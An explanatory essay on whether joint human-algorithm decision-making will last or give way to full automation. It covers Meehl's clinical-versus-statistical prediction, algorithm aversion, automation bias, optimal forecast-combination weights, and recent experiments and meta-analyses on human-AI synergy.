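# Will people and algorithms keep deciding together, or will machines end up deciding alone?

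## The question and the two answers to it

Many decisions that people once made alone now involve an algorithm, a fixed procedure that turns data into a prediction or a recommendation. Banks score borrowers with statistical models, hospitals run software that marks suspicious spots on scans, and weather forecasters start from a computer-generated forecast. A person still takes part in most of these cases. People who study and build these systems disagree about whether that will last.

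A loan officer can decide alone on an application for a loan of 20,000 dollars, after reading the file and talking with the applicant. A scoring model can also decide alone, by computing a probability of default from income, debts and payment history and refusing anyone above a cut-off. Or the officer can look at the model's score and then decide. The bank can also split up the applications, so that the model approves everyone with less than a 3 per cent chance of default, refuses everyone above 20 per cent and passes the rest to the officer. Splitting up cases like this is called deferral.

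A hybrid decision is one that a person and an algorithm both contribute to, whoever has the final say. The advised officer and the deferring model make such decisions, and so does a bank that averages the officer's estimate with the model's.

An officer can improve on the model in two ways. She may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the model lacks, such as a signed job offer the applicant has just shown her. Or she may have the same facts but make different mistakes. Error correlation measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how much the person and the machine tend to err in the same direction on the same cases. A second opinion adds little when the correlation is high, as when both underrate self-employed applicants, but unrelated mistakes will often offset each other.

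Whether a hybrid "works" depends on what one compares it with. Augmentation means that the hybrid does better than the person alone. Synergy, which some researchers call complementarity, means that it does better than either the person or the machine alone. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* gives an example of each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, people with an AI system 69 per cent and the system alone 73 per cent, which is augmentation without synergy. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone reached 81 per cent, the system alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent, which is synergy. A seller of medical software can thus truthfully report that doctors do better with the product, even where the product would do better alone.

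Both sets of figures come from studies published between 2020 and 2023, and algorithms have been improving faster than people. If the bird classifier's accuracy rises from 73 to 95 per cent, the pair may improve with it and stay ahead, because people still notice things that the classifier misses. The hybrid is then a stable end state, meaning that it lasts even as the algorithm keeps improving. But people may instead end up mostly overruling correct answers. In that case the hybrid was a transitional phase, meaning that it beat the algorithm alone only until the algorithm improved enough.

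### Where the dispute began

The argument is older than modern AI. In the 1940s many psychologists doubted that they could learn anything about one patient from statistics about a group. Gordon Allport, a leading personality psychologist, argued that one had to understand the individual. If 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, in his view, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so.

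Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, treated this as something to test. His 1954 book compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs up a case in his head, with statistical prediction, in which the information is combined using an equation or table fixed in advance. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces several of the comparisons Meehl collected. In one, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 first-year students by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Experienced counsellors predicted the same grades using those two numbers, several further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The clerk's predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.45 and 0.70 in the two groups of students, and the counsellors' at 0.35 and 0.69. The difference was not significant, so the counsellors' experience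 and extra information had not measurably improved their predictions.

The sociologist Ernest Burgess used a crude method to predict how 1,000 prisoners in Illinois would do on parole. For each man he counted how many of 21 factors pointed towards success and how many against, without weighting any of them. Two prison psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than this method when they predicted success (85 and 80 per cent right, against 76) but much less accurate when they predicted failure (30 and 51 per cent, against 69). The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown number of men as "doubtful", while Burgess classified everyone.

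Across 16 to 20 such studies, depending on which ones a reader admits, Meehl found the statistical method equal or superior in all but one. He cautioned that nearly all the studies predicted one of three things (success in training or school, reoffending, or recovery from severe mental illness), that the skill of the clinicians was often unknown, and that some equations had an unfair advantage because their makers had fitted them to the same cases they then "predicted". The result still held up when Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000. Meehl, in a later preface that Pollock quotes, put the share in which the clinician's informal method was more accurate at no more than 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent include ties as well as wins for the formula, so experts are rarely better than the formula, though not necessarily worse in most cases. They also cost far more than a clerk who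 applies it.

People who consult both an expert and a formula still need a rule for which to follow when the two disagree. In *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), Grove reviews Meehl's work and lists among Meehl's main contributions that he convinced the field, despite many objections, that the choice between expert and formula was real.

Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for the other side. Suppose an equation gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stay with the equation. The broken leg is a pure case of private information because it is decisive, easy to verify, and so rare that no one thought to include it in the formula.

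But a person allowed to overrule the formula for a broken leg may also overrule it for a weaker reason, such as a limp. In one study in Meehl's 1954 book, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than the equation, though this result was only of borderline significance. Access to the statistical table did, however, bring the poor predictors up to the level of the good ones. In present terms, the study found augmentation for the weaker counsellors but no synergy for any of them.

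People were far better at observing the relevant features of a case than at combining them into a prediction. In another of Meehl's cases, skilled judges read first interviews and rated particular features of them. A very simple index built from those ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the later outcome in 47 new cases. When the same judges predicted the outcome directly from the same interviews, they did no better than chance. So the "statistical" side of these contests often depended on human observation, and the formula replaced the last step of weighing those observations.

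In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch found that combining a model's forecasts with a manager's beat either one alone in all five business forecasting problems they studied. They isolated the managers' intuition, the part of a manager's forecast that the model could not account for. On average, the combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was 0.09, or 16 per cent, higher than that of the best single input. This implies that the best single input had an R² of around 0.56. They also examined giving the model and the manager equal weight, a rule of thumb that needs no further statistics.

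Five problems is a small sample, and Blattberg and Hoch themselves discussed why their result departed from earlier research on experts. Both arrangements are hybrids, but they gave opposite results. One clear difference is how the human judgment was combined with the equation. The counsellors saw the equation's answer and then made up their own minds. In Blattberg and Hoch's study, a formula combined the two, so a manager with a strong hunch could shift the forecast only as far as his fixed weight allowed.

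### Two ways to misuse advice

People sometimes reject a machine's advice when they should take it, and sometimes take it when they should reject it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the tendency and traced it to seeing algorithms make mistakes. People lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same error, even when they have watched the algorithm do better overall. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) proposes letting people adjust the output, even slightly, because they will then use an algorithm that they know to be imperfect. Such a hybrid may exist mainly to get people to use the model. Their adjustments can make the results worse than the model's alone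 but still better than what people would have achieved without it.

Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The term comes from research in the 1990s on pilots in automated cockpits. A loan officer shows this bias by refusing a sound borrower because the score is low, or by missing a forged payslip because the system raised no alarm. The same officer can show both tendencies, resisting the model for a month after one well-known error and accepting its output unchecked on a busy afternoon.

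### The case for a lasting partnership

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, drew the most quoted version of this view from tournaments in which people played with the help of computers. He claimed that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer playing alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. If he is right, the person contributes largely by deciding what to ask the machine and when to stop and check. That skill need not lose value as machines get stronger, and it might gain value, because a better machine gives a good process more to work with.

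Thomas Malone, who directs the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, told MIT Sloan that combinations of people and algorithms work best when "each party can do the thing they do better than the other". He holds this view although a review of 106 experiments that he co-wrote found that combinations did worse on average than the better party alone. He explains the bird and hotel figures by arguing that whoever is better at a task is probably also better at telling when to trust the other. The people who classified birds knew enough to overrule the system at the right moments, unlike those who read hotel reviews. Malone concludes that firms should redesign the whole process rather than just divide existing subtasks between people and machines. His colleague Michelle Vaccaro expects the most from generative AI, which lets a person draft, edit and redraft with the system, whereas older setups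 gave the person a single verdict to accept or reject.

The strongest case for people and algorithms deciding together is that no formula can include every unusual fact, such as a broken leg, that would make its prediction wrong. New facts of this kind keep arising, and people hear of them first. A machine that learns from the past will be weakest where the present differs from the past, which is also where a mistake is likely to matter. Even a much weaker judge can improve a strong one's decisions if the two err on different cases and someone combines their views sensibly. On this view, the disappointing experiments mostly show that the views were combined badly, and people can learn to combine them better.

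Malone's explanation has a weak point, though. If the party that is better at the task is also the better judge of when to trust the other, then a machine that overtakes people at the task may also become the better judge. It would then make more sense for the machine to decide when to consult the person.

### The case for a passing phase

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expressed the opposing view on Ross Douthat's podcast in February 2026. He said software engineering is in a "centaur phase", named after the half-human, half-horse creature, in which an engineer and AI together outperform either one alone. He said this phase may be "very brief". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, a summary of Business Insider's report on the interview, he compared it to chess. Fifteen to twenty years ago, a person checking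 a computer's moves could beat both an unaided computer and an unaided human, but machines have since surpassed that pairing. He expects the same in software, and he spoke of disruption to entry-level office work within a few years.

The reasoning does not depend on who offers it, though Amodei runs a company that sells such systems and his podcast remark is a forecast with no measurements behind it. As a machine improves, it leaves fewer errors for a person to catch. The person's rate of false alarms has no reason to fall as well, and it may rise, since the remaining cases are the hard ones. At some point, her changes introduce more errors than they fix. She also takes minutes where the machine takes seconds, so she becomes the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed or volume of the whole process. Skill at working with the machine does not keep her useful if another program can learn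 to ask the same questions and run the same checks.

How good a precedent chess is depends a great deal on how much private information people have in other fields. Everything that bears on a chess move is on the board, so a human player has no relevant facts that the machine lacks. A programmer, however, may know that the customer does not really want what the specification describes. Those who expect joint decision-making to be a short phase can answer that such knowledge stays private only until somebody writes it down or the machine can ask the customer. A system that reads ordinary text also doesn't need a separate column for each new kind of fact, as Meehl's equation did. Their opponents can answer that people never write down much of what they know about a situation, sometimes because they did not know it mattered until the question came up. The amount of private information left once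 a machine can read and ask questions is an empirical matter, and it probably differs from field to field.

### Four reasons for keeping a person

The reason given so far for keeping a person involved is that it makes decisions more accurate. That reason no longer holds once the person's interventions do more harm than good, and the evidence from Meehl onwards suggests that in some fields they did so from the start.

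Cost can favour either removing the loan officer or keeping her. Once a scoring model exists, one more score costs almost nothing and the officer's time becomes the main expense. A bank might then drop her even though she still adds a little accuracy, because applicants go to the lender that answers at once. Meehl wrote in a 1986 paper that charging a person or the taxpayer ten times as much for a less accurate forecast was not sound ethical practice, however much warmer it felt to the forecaster. For a decision that comes up only twice a year, though, building a model or supplying its data may cost more than it saves. Deferral is a middle course that uses the officer's time only on the applications where her judgement is most likely to change the outcome.

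A person can also protect against rare failures of the machine, and average accuracy is a poor measure of that protection. Suppose that the model decides 2,000 applications a week, and that in a normal week the officer corrects 5 wrong decisions and spoils 10 right ones. Over a year, her changes result in about 260 fewer correct decisions. But suppose also that once a year a faulty data feed sets every applicant's income to zero, which would make the model wrongly refuse 1,400 people that week. If she notices at the end of the first of five working days, she prevents 1,120 of those refusals, far more than the 260 correct decisions lost over the year. A ten-week trial would miss the bad week about four times out of five, and the bank would then conclude that it should remove her.

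This protection works only if the officer is still paying attention and can still tell a sensible decision from an absurd one. Automation bias undermines her attention most when the model has been right for months. She may also gradually lose her own judgment by relying on the machine, which is called deskilling, so a very reliable machine can weaken the safeguard against its own failures. And if a simple alarm on the data feed would catch the failure, it would cost less than employing her to do so.

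The remaining reason is authority, or accountability. Someone has to be able to explain the refusal, hear the appeal and take the blame, and in some fields the law requires a human to do so. Part of Allport's complaint still applies here. Meehl listed among the sources of resistance to his findings a feeling that predicting people's behaviour by equation treats them as things. He was impatient with this feeling, and it is a bad argument about accuracy. But an applicant who wants a person to hear her out before the bank refuses her may not be making a claim about accuracy, and in that case a better model would not meet her objection. This reason lasts only until legislators or the public change their minds, and the human's role can become a formality if the officer signs whatever the model recommends.

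People can therefore stay in a hybrid for one reason after another reason for keeping them has gone. The bank may find that its officers no longer improve ordinary decisions and stop using them for those, but keep two to watch for breakdowns and one more to hear appeals. The predictions that people will still be signing loan decisions in 2040 and that their judgement will have stopped adding anything by 2030 could both turn out right. Amodei's remark was about whether engineer and AI together will keep doing better work than the AI alone. Malone's advice is about how to organise work so that both contribute, and the experiments behind it, all from 2023 or earlier, cannot show how long the gains will last as the machines improve. The two views conflict only when they concern the same decision and the same reason for keeping a person in it, as they often do when that reason is accuracy.

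## When a person's judgement improves a machine's

Whether a person makes a machine's forecasts more accurate depends on how large each one's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, showed how to use these quantities to find the best weights for two forecasts. They had statistical models in mind, and one of their examples, reproduced in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), combines two models' predictions of the passenger miles flown in 1953. The algebra is the same when one of the forecasters is a person.

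### The best weight for each forecast

Suppose that a loan officer and a model each estimate what a self-employed applicant will earn next year. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many applicants. Let s_h be the spread of the officer's errors (their standard deviation, roughly their typical size), s_m the spread of the model's errors, and r the error correlation. The bank gives the officer's estimate a weight w and the model's estimate the remaining 1 − w. The combined error is then w times her error plus 1 − w times the model's. Its variance, which is the square of its spread, is

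w²·s_h² + (1 − w)²·s_m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_m

Multiplying this out and sorting it by powers of w gives

s_m² − 2w·(s_m² − r·s_h·s_m) + w²·(s_h² + s_m² − 2r·s_h·s_m)

The first term is the model's error variance when it decides alone. The last bracket is the variance of the gap between the two estimates, which is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. Plotted against w, the whole expression is therefore a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point lies at

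w = (s_m² − r·s_h·s_m) / (s_h² + s_m² − 2r·s_h·s_m)

The officer deserves a positive weight only if the top of this fraction is positive, which requires r to be below s_m/s_h. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, gives a version of this condition that covers both parties, in which the two weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller spread divided by the larger.

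The officer can improve the result without being as accurate as the model. If her errors are typically twice as large as the model's, she improves it as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. If hers are ten times as large, the correlation has to be below 0.1. Correlations that low may be hard to find. *Combining Forecasts* (2020), a research review, reports that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so, and that errors rarely tend to cancel each other.

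When r is above s_m/s_h, the best weight on the officer's estimate is negative, so the bank should move its estimate away from hers. This happens when she makes the same mistakes as the model, but larger ones. Suppose both overrate applicants who have just had a good year, and she overrates them more. If her estimate is above the model's, that is a sign that the model's is already too high. With a weight of −0.05 on hers, a model estimate of 50,000 dollars and an officer's estimate of 60,000 combine to 49,500. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) report in *Too similar to combine?* that forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which here would mean leaving the officer out. That is not optimal, but it has some merit, because estimates of negative weights are very unreliable.

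### A machine that keeps improving

Suppose the officer's errors have a spread of 1 (say, 10,000 dollars) and a correlation of 0.5 with the model's errors. If the model's spread is 0.7, the best weight on the officer's estimate is about 0.18. Combining the estimates at that weight cuts the error variance by 5 per cent, from 0.49 for the model alone to about 0.465. A plain average would raise it to about 0.55. If the model's spread is 0.5, the best weight on the officer's estimate is zero, so her estimate adds nothing.

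To see how long a hybrid could last, suppose the model starts out level with the officer and its spread halves every four years. The rate is invented, but a different one would only lengthen or shorten the timetable.

| Year | Spread of the model's errors | Best weight on the officer | Error variance: model alone | Error variance: plain average | Error variance: best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
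| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.707 | 0.637 | 0.612 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.500 | 0.552 | 0.473 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.354 | 0.487 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.250 |

The plain average stops helping after about 1.5 years and the best combination after 4 years. Most of the benefit disappears early, with the best combination cutting the model's error variance by a quarter at the start, about 5 per cent in year 2 and about 1 per cent in year 3. How long the officer helps also depends heavily on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8 the officer stops helping after about 1.3 years, and at 0.25 after 8 years.

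In this example the bank knows the best weight, but a real bank would have to estimate it from past cases. Claeskens and colleagues show that, if that estimate is independent of the new forecasts, estimation error raises the combination's variance by the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. The combination therefore beats the model alone only if the typical error in the weight is smaller than the best weight. With independent cases and an ordinary regression, the bank would need about 19 past cases for this when the model's spread is 0.7. When the spread is 0.55, the best weight is only 0.04 and the bank would need about 300.

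Fewer than 300 past cases may still apply. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this research, lists error variances that stay the same over time among the conditions for the original method. A model that keeps improving does not meet that condition. The results also arrive late. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts whose errors become known only some periods later. The bank in the example has to wait a year to find out what an applicant earned, and may have replaced the model by then.

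Forecasters have long known that a plain average often beats weights estimated to be optimal, which Claeskens and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated weights. The plain average needs no such estimates and is hard to beat when the forecasters are about equally good, as the managers and models that Blattberg and Hoch studied in 1990 may have been. It is a bad rule once one forecaster is clearly better. In the table, averaging does more harm than good from the second year on.

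### Private information

The timetable assumes that the correlation stays at 0.5 while the machine improves. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, clarify this assumption with a model. They imagine a large pool of separate, equally informative clues about the answer. The person and the machine each see some of the clues and forecast by averaging the ones they see. A forecaster with more clues makes smaller errors, and the two forecasters' errors are correlated only because they share some clues.

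It follows from these definitions that r divided by s_m/s_h equals the share of the person's clues that the machine also has. In the table, that share is a half in year 0, about 71 per cent in year 2 and 100 per cent in year 4. So to hold the correlation at 0.5 is to assume that the machine ends up knowing everything the officer knows. If some of her clues stay out of its reach, the correlation remains below the threshold and her best weight never falls to zero. (It cannot become negative in this model either, because both forecasters make perfect use of their clues. A negative weight requires a person who handles shared evidence badly.)

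This is close to what the two sides disagree about. Amin and colleagues divide the pool into clues a machine can access, such as past records and test results, and clues it cannot, such as some physical observations made on the spot. They point out that the boundary can move when machines get new sensors or learn to handle new kinds of data.

Even if the officer always has some private information, it may be worth little when she reports only a number. Suppose there are 100 clues. The model has 80 of them, and the officer has 20, including 5 that the model lacks. The best weight for her estimate is then 0.07, and including it reduces the model's error variance by about 1.8 per cent. Telling the model her 5 private clues instead would reduce it by about 5.9 per cent. Her estimate averages those 5 clues with 15 that the model already has, so most of their value is lost. Similarly, the observations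 of Meehl's interview judges were worth more than their verdicts. An officer who reports that the applicant has a signed job offer may improve the decision more than one who gives her own estimate of his income.

### What her time costs

The accuracy the officer adds has to be worth at least as much as her time costs. Suppose that lowering the error variance by 1 is worth 100 dollars per application and that her time costs 5 dollars. With a correlation of 0.5, the accuracy she adds is worth less than her time after about a year and a half, although she could keep improving the estimates until year 4.

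With a correlation of 0, she never stops improving them, but her contribution shrinks. It is worth 50 dollars per application in year 0, 5 dollars in year 4, which just covers her time, and 37 cents in year 8. If accuracy were worth ten times as much, she would still cover her cost only until about year 7.5, because once the model is far ahead, each halving of its errors cuts her contribution to about a sixteenth. Delay shortens this period wherever a late answer is worth less than an early one.

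The officer spends some time working out what the model has missed. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, note that this takes attention to find the relevant facts in what may be long texts, and expertise and statistical reasoning to tell which of them the recommendation already reflects. They trained a language model to read a text, such as a radiologist's report, alongside another system's recommendation and pick out findings that would allow a better decision than the best one possible from the recommendation alone. They report that these findings improved the decisions of both people and language models. A tool like this could lower the cost of human review, but the bank could equally send the findings straight to another machine.

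### Dividing the cases

A fixed weight treats every case alike, but private information tends to matter a great deal in a few cases and not at all in the rest. Suppose that in 98 of 100 applications the model's error variance is 0.16 and the officer's is 1. In the other two she knows something decisive, so her error variance is 0.25 and the model's is 4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 in both groups, the best fixed weight on her judgement is about 0.04, which reduces the overall error variance by half a per cent compared with using the model alone. Giving her those two applications and leaving the rest to the model reduces it by 32 per cent.

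Deferral can therefore improve decisions long after averaging has stopped helping, but someone has to pick the right cases. If the officer also decides nine ordinary applications herself for every two in which she has decisive information, the gain disappears. This is the difficulty with Meehl's broken leg. The officer can mistake some ordinary cases for exceptions and still improve on the machine, but not many.

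Researchers have developed methods for teaching a model when to pass a case to a person. Amin and colleagues summarise two theoretical results relevant to these methods. Donahue and colleagues showed in 2022 that a person and a machine can do better together than either would alone when each has better information about a different group of cases. Peng and colleagues showed in 2025 that, except under restrictive conditions, no rule is guaranteed to beat both the person and the machine without data on how their forecasts relate to each other and to the outcome. A bank that knows only the average accuracy of its officer and its model lacks this data. It needs records of who was right on which applications, and it stops collecting them once the model decides most applications alone.

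### The reply from comparative advantage

People who expect humans to keep a role often appeal to comparative advantage, the idea that two parties can gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. The economist David Ricardo applied it to trade between countries in 1817. Suppose that in an hour the bank's computer can assess 1,000 applications or settle 50 complaints, while the officer can assess 10 applications or settle 5 complaints. In the time it takes to settle one complaint, the computer could assess 20 applications, but the officer could assess only 2. The bank therefore gets more done if she handles complaints, even though the computer is faster at both tasks.

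This argument that she will have useful work to do is sound, provided that computing time is scarce. If the bank can cheaply rent a second computer, her advantage is worth little, and the argument doesn't guarantee her a decent wage. But even when computing time is scarce, the argument is a reason to give her different work, not to have her review loan applications.

Comparative advantage can keep a loan officer in the lending decision only if the decision breaks down into steps and she is relatively good at one of them, such as telephoning the applicant's employer. She and the machine then still decide together, but comparative advantage does not establish that her step is worth having. That depends on whether the step produces information the model would otherwise lack, and whether she can get that information more cheaply than a machine could.

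### Why people miss the best weight

In most real hybrids, a person sees the machine's advice and decides how much weight to give it without using a formula. Amin and colleagues focus on one way this goes wrong, correlation neglect, in which the person treats the machine's advice as independent of her own information when both rest partly on the same evidence. Laboratory experiments have found this error in people who combine several sources, and economists have measured it in radiologists.

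One of their examples, taken a step further, shows how large the mistake can be. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 per cent of the sick and 1 per cent of the healthy. After one flag, the patient has a 6.5 per cent chance of being ill, and after two independent flags, the chance is 83.1 per cent. But if both flags come from the same smudge on the same scan, the chance is still 6.5 per cent, and a doctor who neglects the correlation will believe it is 83.1 per cent.

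Amin and colleagues then work out what happens to a person with this habit as the machine improves. The result depends on the overlap, the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. They measure ability by precision, the inverse of error variance, and plot a case in which the person's own information is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. Their formulas give the following turning points for that case:

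| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with the machine's advice is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | until the machine is about 1.55 times as precise as the person | after that |
| 0.67 | until the machine is about 0.68 times as precise | from 0.68 to about 1.10 times | after that |
| 0.85 | until the machine is equally precise | never | after that |

At an overlap of 0.67, a weak machine's advice makes a person's decisions worse, because she counts the shared evidence twice and learns little that is new. Even at an overlap of 0.45, synergy ends when the machine's errors are about 80 per cent as large as hers. In this model, double counting is the only reason it ends there, because a person who allowed correctly for the overlap would still add something beyond that point. Amin and colleagues suggest training people to recognise overlap and designing systems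 that separate what is new in the machine's advice from what the user already knows.

They call automation "inevitable" if machines improve and people's use of them does not, but this is too strong even for their own model. A machine's precision is limited by the clues it can access, so if the person has enough clues that the machine lacks, the machine never improves enough to make automation the better choice. Their finding that automation is never the best choice when people combine information perfectly is also too strong as practical advice, because it leaves out the cost of the person's time.

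A careful person could in principle avoid the mistake of correlation neglect, but Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, describe a difficulty that remains even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of many experiments at almost no cost. She can then easily learn how its predictions relate to her own. But running the experiments is expensive, so she does not know how closely its predictions follow the actual results. She wants a rule for using the model's predictions that does not make her worse off under any possibility she takes seriously and makes her better off under at least one.

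Byun and Wilder prove that she can find one if two conditions hold. She must be confident that the model's predictions follow the truth to at least some minimum degree, and her errors and the model's must be uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors may be positively correlated, their exact condition is

γ < δ × (the share of the variance in her own predictions that is noise)

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the model's, and δ is the smallest between the model's predictions and the truth. (Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two spreads.) If δ is 0.5 and 20 per cent of the variance in her predictions is noise, γ has to be below 0.1. The better she is at predicting, the less shared error she can tolerate. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat her own predictions only when her errors had a larger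 spread than the model's. If she knew how good the model was, she could benefit from any information in its predictions that her own lacked.

These conditions guarantee augmentation, meaning that the person decides better with the machine than alone. Synergy would require more. A rule that fails these conditions may still turn out to help, but she can't be sure of that in advance.

Byun and Wilder then measured the error correlation using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI language models from 2025. On 181 questions from ForecastBench, a test of forecasts about future events, the errors of expert forecasters and the model correlated at 0.963. On 43 survey experiments in social science, where both predicted the size of the effects, the correlation was 0.216. They also tried to lower the correlation by changing the model's instructions, for example telling it to argue against the obvious answer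 or to predict and correct human errors. Of 12 combinations of instruction and task, only asking for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments made the correlation negative, at −0.338.

The ForecastBench figure needs caution. The mean squared error was 0.514 for the experts and 0.451 for the model, but answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Byun and Wilder do not explain why the experts did so much worse than that. If a problem in the data or the scoring affected both sets of forecasts, it would also inflate the correlation. Part of any such correlation also comes from the unpredictability of the events. Two people who each give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will make identical errors, even if they chose that number independently.

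The survey experiments look more reliable, and in them people predicted better than the model did. The ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger was about 0.60, well above the correlation of 0.216, so if both sets of predictions were roughly unbiased, Bates and Granger's rule gives the model's some weight. But rescaling the human predictions to correct for systematic error halved their mean squared error, from 0.0104 to 0.0052, and adding the model's predictions to the rescaled ones lowered it only to 0.0051, or to 0.0049 with the contrarian instruction.

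## Experiments comparing people, machines and the two together

A person's judgement adds the most to a machine's forecast when it is given the best weight, but people who see the machine's advice may add much less. To test for synergy, an experiment must measure the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same task. Researchers who don't measure the machine alone can still find augmentation, but they cannot tell whether the person improved on the machine's performance.

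### The review of 106 experiments

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected experiments that measured how people, machines and the two together performed. They started from 5,126 papers and kept 74 peer-reviewed ones, published between January 2020 and June 2023. These contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. Some participants were doctors, while others were students or people doing small paid tasks online.

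The experiments measured performance in different units, such as the share of correct answers or the size of the errors. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combination scored 0.23 below whichever party was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the experiments did not show synergy. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen score from the combination would beat one from the better party about 44 per cent of the time. The experiments did show augmentation on average, because the combination scored 0.64 higher than people alone (0.53 to 0.74). Under the same assumption, it would beat them about 67 per cent of the time.

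About 85 per cent of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and in these the combination scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the machine alone. In the roughly 10 per cent that involved creating something, such as a text or a picture, it scored 0.19 above. With only 34 such comparisons, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true gain could be zero, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides up more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the machine filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate subtasks in advance. The average gain in those was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to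 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the combination helped.

### Who was better alone

How well the combination performed depended on whether people or the machine were better at the task alone, and this is the result that bears most on how long hybrids will last. Where people alone beat the machine alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. Where the machine alone was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. If people were better in 30 per cent of comparisons and the machine in 70 per cent, the overall average would be about −0.24, close to the actual result. The reverse mix would give a gain of 0.16.

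The experiment with hotel reviews shows how such a loss can arise. Participants read a review, saw the system's verdict and sometimes a description of its accuracy on reviews of that type, and then decided whether the review was fake. People working without the system were right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Those who saw its verdicts were right 69 per cent of the time, but would have been right 73 per cent of the time if they had copied every verdict.

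Suppose, to take an invented figure, that participants overruled the system on 20 of every 100 reviews. To lower accuracy from the system's 73% to 69%, they must have corrected 8 mistakes and changed 12 right answers to wrong ones. If they had chosen the 20 reviews at random, they would have corrected only about 5 mistakes, so they had some ability to tell when the system was wrong. But when there are only two possible answers, overruling the system improves accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases overruled.

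The same researchers used the same procedure for pictures of birds, with participants from the same pool and a system that was again right 73 per cent of the time. People were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the system, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the system's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Because the system was equally accurate in both tasks, the comparison fits Malone's explanation that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine.

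This evidence favours the view that people and machines will decide together only for a time. Machines are improving faster than people, so they will overtake people at many tasks. If the pairs then perform like those in the review, their gain of 0.46 will become a loss of 0.54.

But Vaccaro and colleagues compared different tasks rather than following one task as the machine improved. People may be bad at spotting fake reviews because nobody ever tells them which were fake, and that would be true however good the machine was. Their review cannot show whether people who know birds would still improve on a classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time.

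In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person also made the final decision. The losses show what tends to happen when a weaker judge can overrule a stronger one. They provide little evidence about systems in which a formula limits the weight given to the person's judgment, or in which the machine refers only the cases that are difficult for it to a person. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments mostly tested systems that sort cases into categories, and that they predate the leading language models.

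### What the referees objected to

Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* shows that referees pressed the authors on several of these points before publication. The first version covered only 25 papers, all from 2021, and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. One referee found a single year too narrow, so the authors extended the period. Another wanted less about GPT-3 and more about which features of an experiment were associated with synergy. In revision, the authors dropped the GPT-3 experiments and added an analysis of those features, which produced the finding about whether people or machines were better alone.

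A third referee objected to comparing averages at all, arguing that people supervise algorithms in high-stakes work because they fear rare, serious errors. Even an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the referee said, can cripple a software system. The referee expected that as technology progressed, people and algorithms together would rarely beat the better of the two on average, but did not think this would end joint work. The journal's editor told the authors to address this concern.

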